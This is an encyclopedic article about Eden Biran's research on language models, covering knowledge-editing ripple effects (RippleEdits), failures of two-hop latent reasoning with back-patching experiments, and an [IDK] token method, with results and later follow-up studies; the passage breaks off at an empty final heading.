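# Eden Biran: published research on knowledge and reasoning inside language models

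## Eden Biran's career and publications in public sources

Eden Biran studies how large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, handle factual knowledge. Biran's known work consists of three papers published between July 2023 and December 2024, all listing Tel Aviv University as Biran's affiliation. The papers cover what happens to related facts when someone changes one fact inside a model, why a model that can recall two facts separately often fails to combine them, and how to train a model to signal that it doesn't know an answer. Each paper has four or five authors, who made its claims jointly.

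### Publications, 2023–2024

The earliest of the three papers is *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023). It is about knowledge editing, which means changing one fact in a trained model without retraining the whole model. Biran is the second of five authors. The group posted a preprint in July 2023, and the journal *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (TACL) published the paper in 2024. The journal's page for the paper also records a presentation at NAACL 2024, a conference on language processing.

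Biran is the first author of only one paper, the study of two-step questions by Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), *Hopping Too Late*. The group collected its data from Wikidata, a public database of facts, in April 2024 and released a preprint in June. In November Biran and colleagues published it in the proceedings of EMNLP, a large conference on language processing that met that year in Miami. Computer scientists in this area usually put the person who did most of the work first, so *Hopping Too Late* is the closest thing in the record to a project of Biran's own. (The convention is loose, and it does not reveal who had which idea.)

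Biran is third of four authors on the last paper, *I Don't Know* (Cohen, Dobler and colleagues, 2024). It describes a training method built around an extra vocabulary token, [IDK], which stands for "I don't know". The programme of NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, lists the paper as a poster on 13 December 2024, the same month as the preprint.

| Subject | Preprint | Publication | Biran's position | Authors in order |
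|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge editing | July 2023 | TACL, volume 12, pages 283–298 (2024) | Second of five | Cohen, Biran, Yoran, Globerson, Geva |
| Two-step questions | June 2024 | EMNLP 2024, pages 14113–14130 | First of five | Biran, Gottesman, Yang, Geva, Globerson |
| The [IDK] token | December 2024 | NeurIPS 2024, poster | Third of four | Cohen, Dobler, Biran, de Melo |

The software and data for the first two papers are on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, under an account named "edenbiran". Those for the [IDK] paper are under an account named with Roi Cohen's first name and the initials of Cohen's institute. Biran therefore probably maintained the public code for the two papers written mainly at Tel Aviv, although an account name is weak evidence of who wrote the programs.

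### Co-authors

Biran has eight co-authors across the three papers. Roi Cohen, Mor Geva and Amir Globerson each appear twice and the other five once.

In 2023 everyone on the knowledge-editing paper was at Tel Aviv University's Blavatnik School of Computer Science. Geva and Globerson also listed Google Research, and according to a note on the title page, Geva did the work at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. On the two-step paper a year later, Globerson again listed both the university and Google Research, while Geva listed only the university.

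Geva's research is close to the subject of that second paper. According to her Tel Aviv University staff page, *Dr. Mor Geva*, she is an assistant professor of computer science and a visiting researcher at Google Research who studies the inner workings of large language models. She earned her doctorate at Tel Aviv and then held postdoctoral positions at Google DeepMind and the Allen Institute for AI. She is the last author of the 2024 paper that introduced Patchscopes, a method for getting a model to describe its internal states in words. *Hopping Too Late* relies on this method for much of its evidence.

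Globerson has a first degree in computer science and physics and a 2006 doctorate in computational neuroscience, both from the Hebrew University, according to his biography, Tel Aviv University's *Prof. Amir Globerson*. After postdoctoral work in Toronto and at MIT, he joined the Hebrew University's computer science faculty in 2008, then moved to Tel Aviv in 2015. A second Tel Aviv University biography, also titled *Prof. Amir Globerson*, lists five paper awards at machine-learning conferences. Before *Hopping Too Late*, he and Geva worked together on a 2023 study of how language models recall facts.

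Geva and Globerson are the last two authors on both Tel Aviv papers, with Geva last on the first and Globerson last on the second. Senior researchers usually appear in those positions, so one of them may have supervised Biran, but co-authorship doesn't establish this and neither title page lists a supervisor.

Cohen is the link between the Tel Aviv papers and the later one. On the 2023 title page Cohen is at Tel Aviv; by December 2024 the affiliation is the Hasso Plattner Institute (HPI) and the University of Potsdam, in Germany. An interview on the institute's site, Hasso Plattner Institute's *What if AI admitted its weaknesses?*, introduces Cohen and Konstantin Dobler as doctoral students of Gerard de Melo, the paper's last author. Biran was thus the only author of the [IDK] paper outside Potsdam. The interview deals with the [IDK] method at some length and mentions neither Biran nor de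 Melo's part in it, and the paper's acknowledgements name funding for the three Potsdam authors but none for Biran. (The two-step paper did have Israeli funding, from Tel Aviv University's Center for AI and Data Science and the Israeli Science Foundation.)

Less public information is available about the other co-authors. Underline's speaker profile of Ori Yoran, third author on the knowledge-editing paper, describes a doctoral candidate at Tel Aviv University interested in systems that carry out complex tasks, including answering questions that take several steps of reasoning. Daniela Gottesman and Sohee Yang, the second and third authors on *Hopping Too Late*, listed Tel Aviv University and University College London, respectively, as their affiliations.

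### Gaps in the record

Bibliographies list different numbers of papers by Biran, largely because they differ in coverage and update dates. In September 2026, the author page *Eden Biran* in the ACL Anthology, an online archive of research on language processing, listed only the knowledge-editing and two-step papers. The Anthology does not cover NeurIPS, so it omits the [IDK] paper. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists the same two papers and their preprints on its page *Eden Biran*, but the dblp team last updated that record on 15 November 2024, a month before the NeurIPS poster session. CSAuthors lists all three papers on its page *Eden Biran*. It is safe to treat the three as one person's work because their title pages give Biran the same affiliation and Cohen is a co-author on both the first and the last.

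The Anthology page is good evidence that the archive had added no further papers under the same name by September 2026. It is much weaker evidence that Biran did no further research, since Biran could have published at a machine-learning conference, released a preprint or worked at a company that publishes little.

Public sources contain almost nothing about Biran's education or employment. None of the three bibliographies lists a thesis, but indexes of this kind seldom include master's theses. The papers' title pages give an institution without a degree or job title, as is usual in the field. The last dated affiliation is Tel Aviv University in December 2024, but researchers often list the institution where they did the work, which they may have left by the time the paper comes out. Biran's present position is unknown. The sources also include no interview, essay or public statement by Biran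 on AI risk or AI policy, and technical papers on factual recall are a poor basis for guessing at such views.

### Tokens, layers, hidden representations and fact triplets

Four basic ideas recur in the papers, and they can all be explained with one prompt from Biran and colleagues: "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The correct continuation is Yoko Ono, because John Lennon performed "Imagine" and Ono was his wife.

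A language model first splits this prompt into tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. "Spouse" may be a single token, while a rarer name may take several. The model then assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In greedy decoding, the simplest way of generating text, the program adds the most probable token to the prompt and runs the model again. To answer "Yoko Ono", the model therefore produces "Yoko" before "Ono". The vocabulary is fixed during use, but developers can add a token and train the model to use it, as with [IDK].

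To predict the next token, the model passes every token in the prompt through a series of processing steps called layers. The layers run in a fixed order, and each has its own parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Larger models tend to have more layers. In *Hopping Too Late*, the models with about seven or eight billion parameters have 32 layers, and Meta's LLaMA 3 70B, with 70 billion, has 80.

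At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers, typically several thousand long, called the token's hidden representation. If the example prompt is eight tokens long, a 32-layer model computes 256 such lists before its first prediction. At the start, the list for "Imagine" depends on little more than the word itself. Each layer then updates the list using two main components. Attention brings in information from other tokens in the prompt, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token's list separately. After several layers, the list for "Imagine" can carry information that isn't in the prompt, such as who performed the song.

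In the models that Biran's group studied, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The representation at "Imagine" can therefore include information from "the performer of" but not from "is". The model makes its prediction at the final token, "is", where it can use information from the entire prompt. Anything the model computes at "Imagine" has to reach "is" before it can affect the answer.

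None of those numbers comes with a label, so researchers need some independent way of writing down the facts they are looking for. They use fact triplets, which consist of a subject, a relation and an object. The example contains two:

- (Imagine, performer, John Lennon)
- (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono)

The object of the first triplet is the subject of the second, so the two can be chained into one question. Leaving the object out of a triplet turns it into a test. For example, (John Lennon, spouse, ?) becomes "The spouse of John Lennon is". For both Tel Aviv papers, the researchers took triplets from Wikidata and turned them into English with handwritten templates for each relation. Two of the test collections in the [IDK] paper, LAMA and PopQA, also consist of facts in this form, rephrased as questions or incomplete sentences.

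In the knowledge-editing paper, Cohen and colleagues treat a model's knowledge as if it were a large collection of triplets, which lets them state exactly which facts should change after an edit. Triplets are a convenience for the researcher, and nobody has found a table of them inside a model. To find out whether a model holds a particular fact, Cohen and colleagues have to test its behavior, usually by checking whether it supplies the right object when given the subject and relation in various wordings. *Hopping Too Late* uses a similar standard, under which a model "knows" who performed "Imagine" if it completes "The performer of Imagine is" with John Lennon. This definition is workable but fairly weak, since a model can complete one sentence correctly and still get another wrong that depends on the same fact.

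## Testing whether an edited fact changes related facts

Developers edit facts in a language model because the world changes or the model learned something wrong, and retraining a large model is expensive. Until 2023, researchers mostly tested whether an edited model gave the new answer under different wordings and whether unrelated facts had stayed the same. Cohen and colleagues pointed out that neither test checks the other facts that should change as a result of the edit. A model edited to say that the footballer Lionel Messi has moved from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami could pass both tests and still say he lives in France.

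Cohen and colleagues write a fact as a triplet and an edit as (e, r, o) → (e, r, o\*), where e is the subject, r the relation, o the old object and o\* the new one. If a relation allows several objects, as "sibling" does, the edit can add o\* and leave the others in place. The ripple effect is the set of other triplets that the model must add, change or delete to match the world after the edit. The size of that set is the edit's "severity". Moving Rome to France would be severe, since the country of the Colosseum and the language spoken in Rome would also have to change. Giving the musician Prince another sibling would affect far fewer facts.

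### Six criteria

Nobody can list every consequence of an edit, so Cohen and colleagues test only facts within two steps of the edited fact's subject or object. They group these tests under six criteria and illustrate them with the made-up fact that Nicholas Carminowe is Prince's sibling.

| Criterion | What the edited model should do | Prince example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Update facts that follow logically from the edit | Prince is now a sibling of Carminowe |
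| Compositionality I | Combine the edit with a fact about the new object | The profession of Prince's sibling can be Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Combine the edit with a fact that leads to the subject | The sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records can be Carminowe, because Prince founded the label |
| Subject aliasing | Apply the edit to other names for the subject | Carminowe is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson |
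| Preservation | Keep the relation's existing objects | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Keep the subject's other, independent facts | Prince's mother is the same |

The two kinds of compositionality differ in where the edited fact falls in the chain. In the first, the edited fact comes before a known fact (o\*, r′, z\*), so the answer is z\*. In the second, it comes after a known fact (e′, r′, e), so the answer is o\*. Both are two-hop queries, which Biran later studied in unedited models.

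### Building RippleEdits

To apply the criteria at scale, the group built a benchmark called RippleEdits from three sets of Wikidata facts. RECENT contains facts that Wikidata's editors modified within 250 days after July 2022, too late for the tested models to have learned them. RANDOM contains facts sampled across ten bands of entities, from obscure to well documented. POPULAR contains facts about subjects whose Wikipedia pages were among the 1,000 most viewed in at least one month between 2020 and 2022.

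The edits in the RECENT set are true. For the other two sets, a program replaced the true object with a false one of the same type, so that the capital of France might become London. The group then wrote rules by hand for 54 relations, stating which other relations depend on each one and how to work out their new objects. The program used these rules and Wikidata to generate test queries. Each edit has 19 to 27 queries on average, depending on the set.

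The group checked 200 queries by hand and found that all were sound and 98.5% were grammatical. The ungrammatical ones contained names in other languages. "Sound" meant only that the subject and object were the right types of thing for the relation, so a query with the wrong expected answer could still pass.

The paper is inconsistent about the benchmark's size. Its abstract gives 5,000 edits, but its breakdown lists 2,000 RECENT, 1,000 RANDOM and 1,000 POPULAR edits, which total 4,000. In *PropMEND*, Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) split 4,686 examples from the three subsets into training, validation and test sets, so the public data probably contain more edits than the breakdown shows.

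### Three editing methods against a sentence in the prompt

Cohen and colleagues tested three methods that change a model's parameters:

- MEND trains a second network to convert the gradient for a new fact into a local edit. (A gradient gives the direction in which to adjust each parameter to make an answer more likely.)
- ROME treats one MLP layer as a lookup table and rewrites a single entry. Mathematically, it adds a rank-one matrix, the product of one column and one row of numbers, to the layer's weights.
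- MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers.

For comparison, they used in-context editing, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged and states the new fact before each question. For the Prince edit, the prompt would begin "Imagine that Nicholas Carminowe would have been the sibling of Prince".

The five models were GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), GPT-J (6 billion), LLaMA (7 billion), GPT-NeoX (20 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion). Only ROME ran on all four open-weight models, and the group tested GPT-3 only with the prompt. An answer counted as correct if the model's next 20 tokens included any name for the expected object. The group scored an edit only if it had succeeded, and a query only if the model had answered it correctly before the edit.

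The parameter-changing methods scored between 38% and 66% when averaged over the criteria. Averaged across the three subsets, the prompt scored more than 10 points higher than ROME on GPT-NeoX and 29 points higher on LLaMA. ROME did better on larger models, but LLaMA with the prompt came close to GPT-3, a model 25 times its size, so the choice of method mattered at least as much as model size.

Even these averages overstate how well the editing methods work. On popular facts, MEMIT with GPT-2 XL averaged 49.6%, largely because it scored 100% on subject aliasing and preservation, which are easier tests. Subject aliasing nearly repeats the question about the edited fact, and a model passes preservation by naming only one of the surviving objects. On the other four criteria, MEMIT averaged about 24%, with 6.7% on logical generalization.

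ROME's logical generalization score on GPT-J was 53.8% for random facts but only 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that edits to famous subjects are harder because more facts depend on them. The filtering could also contribute to the gap, since 76% of queries about popular facts qualified for scoring, compared with 34% for random facts. The random score therefore covers a much smaller selection of questions that the model got right.

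The group also read 200 failures for each of several combinations of model and method. With ROME on LLaMA, the model repeated the old answer in only 20.5% of failures. In 45% it avoided answering, with phrases like "unknown" or "a mystery", and in 34.5% it gave a wrong object or unrelated text. With the prompt, non-answers rose to 71% and wrong or unrelated text fell to 18%. Cohen and colleagues count both kinds of failure as erroneous changes to the model's knowledge, but a non-answer is usually less harmful than a false answer. Non-answers may also explain GPT-3's weak results on logical generalization. In a sample of 100 responses to such queries, it avoided answering 49% of the time, against 28% for LLaMA.

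### How far the results can be trusted

A model that never knew Carminowe's profession cannot report it after the edit, so the filter keeps this from unfairly counting as a failed ripple. But the filter also removes every edit that failed, so two methods may be scored on different questions, and a method that fails on difficult facts can end up with a better average. With GPT-2 XL, an average of 853 of the 2,000 RECENT edits remained, along with 29% of the queries. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) follows the original protocol on 100 popular edits. Between 18 and 99 of them passed the check, depending on the condition, and the authors warn against comparing the scores without allowing for this.

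Liu and colleagues removed the filter so that every method faced the same questions. As a result, a wrong answer could mean either that the model didn't know the related facts or that the edit failed to propagate. They acknowledge this is a problem because many of the questions concern obscure entities. They also found that for 31.9% of the test questions, the answer appears word for word in the edit, so a model can get these right by copying. When they trained a small Llama model further on the new fact, its accuracy on questions about the edit's consequences rose from 11.6% to 76.0% where copying would work, but fell from 9.2% to 7.8% where it wouldn't. This is strong evidence that averaging over all RippleEdits questions can make copying look like reasoning.

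Errors in Wikidata carry over into the benchmark. If Wikidata lacks one of Prince's siblings, a model that names that person gets no credit. The handwritten rules are also debatable. The paper uses Prince's mother as an example of a fact that should not change, but it also describes a rule that siblings have the same mother. Applied to the invented sibling, that rule would give Prince a different mother or a second one. There is often more than one consistent way to revise other facts after a false edit, and the benchmark has to pick one. It also tests only nearby facts, so it wouldn't detect that an edit to the capital of France had changed the model's answer about Poland's population.

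The biggest dispute is over whether a prompt beginning "Imagine that" counts as editing. Liu and colleagues include a similar baseline and state that it "is not a knowledge editing method". They have a point, since the old fact is still in the parameters and returns once the sentence is removed. The wording also presents the new fact as a supposition rather than a correction. And in the experiment the researchers always supplied the right sentence, whereas a system with thousands of corrections would first have to find the relevant one. On the other hand, users mostly care whether the answer is right, and a program can add the sentence without their seeing it.

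Putting the new fact in the prompt is a useful control. LLaMA could often work out the consequences this way, so the failures after ROME edits can't all come from missing knowledge or an inability to combine facts. Many of them must come from how ROME changes the parameters.

### Why edits spread unevenly

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, examined whether gradients could help explain why edits affect some related facts more than others. They measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of an original fact and a related one, which is near 1 when both facts require the same parameter changes and near 0 when the changes have little in common. Using ROME and MEMIT on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 2, they found that edits spread further between facts with similar gradients, with a correlation as high as 0.85.

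Gradient similarity doesn't reflect how statements are logically related, which would explain some odd failures. After an edit making Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The statement and its negation had very similar gradients, so the edit raised the probability of "Syria" for both. Models also tended to answer "Syria" when asked about his language. Edits in one language often didn't carry over to another, where gradient similarity was close to zero. Qin and colleagues call this a correlation and don't propose a fix.

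### Newer methods, 2025–2026

Researchers still regularly use RippleEdits, and editing parameters is still the weaker approach on most of its tests. *SUIT* (2025) compares its own parameter-editing method with two others on 100 popular edits. The others are MEMIT and the newer AlphaEdit, which restricts its changes to protect existing knowledge. AlphaEdit and SUIT scored 100% on subject aliasing. All three methods scored zero on compositionality II, and none scored above 26% on logical generalization, which *ChainEdit* (2025) identifies as the most challenging criterion. These results suggest that after an edit giving Prince a new sibling, a model edited with AlphaEdit or SUIT could name that sibling when asked about Prince under any of his names, but not when asked about the founder of Paisley Park Records.

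Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, ran every method on the same 100 edits and verified that each edit had been applied. Putting the fact in the prompt scored 40% on GPT-J and 44% on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 13% and 15% for ROME and 14% and 17% for AlphaEdit. The unedited Qwen model also scored 15%, so ROME did not improve its score. Singh's own method, which stores edits in an external table, scored 23% on GPT-J and 29% on Qwen.

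In PropMEND, Liu and colleagues modified MEND by training its second network to make the edited model answer questions about an edit's consequences, whereas the original network learned only from rewordings of the edit. On consequences that a model couldn't copy from the edit, PropMEND's accuracy was 22.4%, the same as prompting and higher than MEMIT's 12.7%. On a second dataset, built around well-known entities, PropMEND scored 64.0% on familiar kinds of question but 17.7% when both the entities and the relations were new to its training, while prompting scored 51.9% on those unfamiliar questions. With a second network about 20 times larger and over seven times as many training examples, PropMEND's score rose to 98.5% on familiar questions but stayed at 17.8% on unfamiliar ones. The network seems to have learned particular kinds of consequence, with little general ability to spread an edit.

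Other groups work out the consequences of an edit in advance so that the model doesn't have to. *EchoEdit*, by Shi, Huang and colleagues, leaves the model's parameters unchanged, builds a small graph of the facts that an edit affects, and has the model answer in steps. On Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 53.1% on popular edits and 53.7% on random ones, while MEMIT and AlphaEdit scored between 8% and 10%.

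Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, change the model's parameters, but they first generate related facts and then edit those along with the original. On 839 popular edits, their method scored 72.1% for logical generalization on LLaMA3-8B, compared with 53.8% for ROME. ROME's score is higher than one might expect because Huang and colleagues gave every competing method the related facts too. Their gains come from specifying an edit's consequences in advance, so any that the generator misses may not be updated. A manual audit found that 95.1% of the generated updates were correct, but that figure doesn't measure how many were missing.

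Huang and colleagues also measured damage to facts that should have stayed the same. Across five existing methods on GPT-J, the model went from right to wrong on an average of 65% of those facts, while 63% of the intended consequences took effect. This evidence suggests that unwanted changes are as serious a problem as missing ones.

Singh, Shi, Huang and Liu tested only models with eight billion parameters or fewer. It is unclear how well these methods would work on today's largest models, especially since ROME did better on larger models in 2023.

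Some recent papers use only part of the benchmark. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) keeps the Prince example but covers four of the six criteria, leaving out preservation and the difficult logical generalization. *Understanding and Mitigating Inference-Time Overreliance Using Agentic Memory* (2026) uses the edits to study when models rely too heavily on a system's stored memory, by placing either the old or the new value there. *RippleBench*, by Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues, extends the idea beyond editing with a tool that writes questions to detect side effects of other interventions. In one of their examples, a model may do worse on allergies after developers remove its knowledge of virology.

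## Why models that know two facts fail to combine them

A model may correctly complete "The performer of Imagine is" and "The spouse of John Lennon is" but still get "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" wrong. The longer prompt is a two-hop query, a question that needs two facts in sequence. John Lennon is its bridge entity, the unstated answer that links the two facts. RippleEdits includes queries of this form, but it tests models whose facts have been edited, so the edit itself could cause a failure. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran and colleagues looked for the cause in unedited models. They studied latent reasoning, in which a model combines facts inside its layers without writing the steps.

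### The proposed pathway

The group proposed that a model answers the example query in three stages:

1. In the early layers, the model works out at the token "Imagine" that the performer is John Lennon.
2. In the middle layers, attention carries information about Lennon to the final token, "is".
3. In the later layers, the model retrieves Lennon's spouse at "is" and produces "Yoko Ono".

Because the layers have different parameters, early layers may be able to retrieve a fact that later layers can't. When the prompt names Lennon, the early layers can retrieve the fact about his wife. In the two-hop query, the model first has to identify Lennon. The group hypothesizes that failures occur when the model identifies him too late for the remaining layers to retrieve that fact.

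### Selecting successes and failures

To test this, the group built 82,020 two-hop queries from Wikidata, choosing well-documented entities as the bridges. A model can answer such a query correctly without combining two facts, either by naming a famous person by default or by associating "Imagine" directly with Yoko Ono. The group gave each model two shortened versions of each query, such as "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is", and dropped the query if either produced the right answer. Between 70,000 and 75,000 queries remained for each model.

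The six models were LLaMA 2 (7B and 13B), LLaMA 3 (8B and 70B) and Pythia (6.9B and 12B). The group compared each model's successes with its failures. In a success, the model correctly answered both the two-hop query and the question about the performer. In a failure, it answered the two single-fact questions correctly but not the two-hop query, so the failure was unlikely to come from not knowing one of the facts. After sampling to balance the types of bridge entity, the group had 172 to 656 successes and 202 to 595 failures per model.

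### Finding the bridge entity with Patchscopes

For the example query, Patchscopes gets the model to describe its own hidden representation in four steps:

1. Run the query and save the hidden representation of "Imagine" at one layer.
2. Run a second prompt containing short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, followed by the placeholder "x".
3. Replace the hidden representation of "x" at some layer with the saved one.
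4. Let the model continue, and check whether it describes John Lennon.

The researchers tried every combination of layers and sampled three continuations for each. They counted the bridge entity as found if any continuation named it. By this generous standard, they found it in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and whether the case was a success or a failure. On average, it first appeared between layers 5 and 12 in the five smaller models and between layers 27 and 30 of LLaMA 3 70B's 80 layers.

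They then looked for the final answer at "is". In successes, they found it 71% to 86% of the time, on average at a later layer than the bridge entity had appeared at "Imagine", which fits the proposed order. But they also found the correct answer at "is" in 33% to 65% of failures. Either the models often retrieved the answer and then produced something else, or the test was lenient enough to find answers that the models weren't using. The hypothesis doesn't explain either possibility well.

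### Blocking the flow of information

Attention knockout tests whether the final token, "is", depends on information from "Imagine". At each layer, attention gives every earlier token a score that determines how much information the current token takes from it. The researchers set the score between "is" and "Imagine" to minus infinity across a window of seven layers, which reduced the flow to zero. If the model then stopped answering correctly, it had needed information passed in those layers. Using knockout, Patchscopes and a third method that reads layer updates as words, the researchers detected a transfer in 71% to 97% of cases, mostly in the middle layers.

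The timing of the transfer is some of the best evidence for the hypothesis. In LLaMA 3 8B's successes, the bridge entity appeared at layer 8.9 on average and the transfer began at layer 10.2. In its failures, the transfer began at layer 7.5 but the bridge entity didn't appear until layer 11.9, as though the information had been transferred too early. LLaMA 2 7B and LLaMA 3 70B showed the same reversal. However, failed queries have no correct answer to disrupt, so for those the group counted any change in the generated text. That looser criterion could make transfers look earlier in failures even if the timing were the same.

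### Back-patching

If a model identifies Lennon too late, sending that result back to the early layers should help. The group tested this with back-patching. They ran a query and saved one token's hidden representation at a later layer. Then they ran the same query again and replaced that token's representation at an earlier layer with the saved one, so the saved information passed through some of the layers twice.

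The table gives the results for each model, with "Imagine" standing for the last token of the first hop in every query.

| Model | Layers | Bridge found, successes / failures | Mean first layer, successes / failures | Failures repaired at "Imagine" | Failures repaired at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 56% / 41% | 8.9 / 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 49% / 48% | 7.7 / 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
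| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 46% / 46% | 8.9 / 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 63% / 57% | 27.1 / 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 75% / 78% | 5.4 / 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 73% / 61% | 5.0 / 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

Back-patching corrected between 32% and 66% of failures. In the LLaMA models, it worked slightly better at the final token, "is", than at "Imagine", which led the group to suggest that more failures arise at the final token.

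These rates are upper limits, because a failure counted as repaired if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model has up to 496 pairs. If each pair had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, 39% of failures would count as repaired. Real pairs aren't independent, so this only illustrates how much the number of attempts matters. Under the same rule, 100% of successes counted as still correct after back-patching because only one pair had to leave the answer intact.

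Neither the paper nor its appendices report a control that would help here, such as patching in a representation from an unrelated prompt. The successful pairs do form a pattern. In LLaMA 2 13B, for example, patches at "is" worked best from upper layers to lower ones, as the hypothesis predicts. That makes pure chance unlikely, but it doesn't show how many of the repairs happened only because disturbing the model chanced to produce the right answer.

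The evidence that the bridge entity appears later in failures is also mixed. It appeared three layers later in LLaMA 3 8B but only 0.2 layers later in LLaMA 2 7B, and it appeared slightly earlier in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B. Back-patching had its highest repair rate, 66%, in Pythia 6.9B, so it may help for reasons unrelated to delay.

Biran's group acknowledged that methods for decoding hidden representations are approximate, that other pathways probably exist, and that they hadn't explained how the model handles relations such as "spouse". Back-patching also isn't a practical way to answer questions, because nobody knows in advance which layers to use. The group expected written-out reasoning to work far better. Once a model has written "John Lennon", the name passes through every layer like any other token, and the model has only a single-fact question left to answer.

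### Later tests of the explanation

In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) used Biran's dataset to study what models output when they fail. They reworded the queries in the form "Mozart's mother's spouse is", for which the answer is Leopold. On 568 queries about people, LLaMA 2 7B favored the correct answer 52.3% of the time and the bridge entity, here Mozart's mother, 42.4% of the time. In most failures, the model identified the bridge entity but didn't get from there to the answer. Information about the bridge entity reached the final token at around layer 28 of 32. The last few layers raised the probability of the correct answer, but they raised the bridge entity's probability more. The researchers describe this as partial agreement with Biran's hypothesis, because the timing mattered but the upper layers held some of the relevant knowledge.

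They then built "back attention", a trainable method similar to back-patching that lets layer 6 use hidden representations from later layers before the model runs again. With it, LLaMA 3 8B's accuracy on Biran's dataset rose from 11.5% to 47.8%, and three other models made similar gains. The component learned which information to send back, so the result doesn't depend on choosing the best layers after seeing the answer. Some of the gain may come from training on the task, since the comparison was with the original models.

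The order of the stages holds only on average. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to LLaMA 3 8B and examined 258 two-hop questions for which they could decode both the bridge entity and the answer. In 37.2% of them, the answer became decodable before the bridge entity. For four-hop questions, the figure was 69.8%. They argue that models recall many related facts at once in the early layers and select among them later. On this view, back-patching works by strengthening the early recall of the answer. Both explanations predict that back-patching should help, so Biran's repair rates don't distinguish between them.

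Liu and colleagues also warn that early layers produce noisy Patchscopes output, which may include the name of a common entity, such as a country, by chance. This noise could have made Biran's group overcount, although the group had argued that its approximations could only make it undercount.

Training small models on invented facts avoids some of these problems, because the researchers know what is in the training data. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer model on 40,000 facts and kept 5% of those facts out of its two-hop training examples. The model could answer new two-hop queries if the second fact had appeared in other two-hop examples. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance, even though the lower layers had formed the bridge entity correctly.

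The group's explanation is that when a model recalls a single fact, the lower layers retrieve it and the upper layers only pass the result to the output, so the upper layers never learn to retrieve that fact from a bridge entity. This supports Biran's idea that later layers may lack usable knowledge, but it also means that a model can fail even when it identifies the bridge entity early enough.

A looped model, which runs the same layers more than once, should avoid the problem because its later steps use the same parameters as its earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues ran four layers twice and tested queries whose second fact had appeared only on its own. Accuracy rose to 97% if the first fact had been in two-hop training and to 84% if it hadn't. On questions in ordinary English, the figures were 79% and 66%.

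Looping isn't always enough. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) used a harder test, with bridge entities that appeared in no two-hop training example. Standard and ordinary looped models answered almost none of these questions correctly. Zhang and Chen then designed looped models that pass the bridge entity to the second loop as a token embedding, the form in which a word enters the first layer. Two of the three versions answered almost perfectly when trained only to predict answers. When trained to predict every token, as language models normally are, they improved and then got worse, though they still recalled both facts separately.

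In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), Yao, Du and colleagues also found that depth matters. In small models trained from scratch, the number of layers needed grew linearly with the number of hops, and the training data needed grew exponentially.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas" with "Austin". The researchers found an internal representation of Texas, the bridge entity, and could manipulate it. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, they tested such representations by replacing them with others and checking whether the output changed to match. This is stronger evidence than decoding alone that a model uses the intermediate step, but it comes from a successful answer, so it can't explain failures.

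### Back-patching with images

Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, face a similar problem. To say which country a pictured glacier is in, a model has to recognize the glacier and then recall its location. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, tested 14 such models and found that 11 recalled facts less accurately from images than from text. Of the five models they examined in detail, three lost the most accuracy, and in those a simple classifier could reliably identify the pictured object only from the middle or later layers. In the other two, which lost little or no accuracy, it could do so from the early layers. Late recognition and poor recall went together in these five models, but the sample is small and the models were trained in different ways.

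Back-patching did poorly in this study, recovering 13% of the accuracy gap with a fixed range of layers for each model. Copying early-layer outputs from the corresponding text model recovered 35%, or 16% when the researchers placed them at random positions. The random version still supplied useful information from the text model, so it isn't the control that Biran's study lacked. Written reasoning helped most of the models, raising Pixtral Large's accuracy from 56% to 71%.

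Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, had more success with back-patching across five kinds of task, including counting and arithmetic. Back-patching the image tokens raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on average and closed about 32% of the gap between images and text. As a control, they back-patched text prompts, which produced smaller gains in about 79% of cases. This suggests that back-patching helped mainly by giving early layers a more text-like version of the image, and less by adding computation. For factual recall, the task closest to Biran's, the gains were only 0.3 to 2.4 points.

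### Current models without written reasoning

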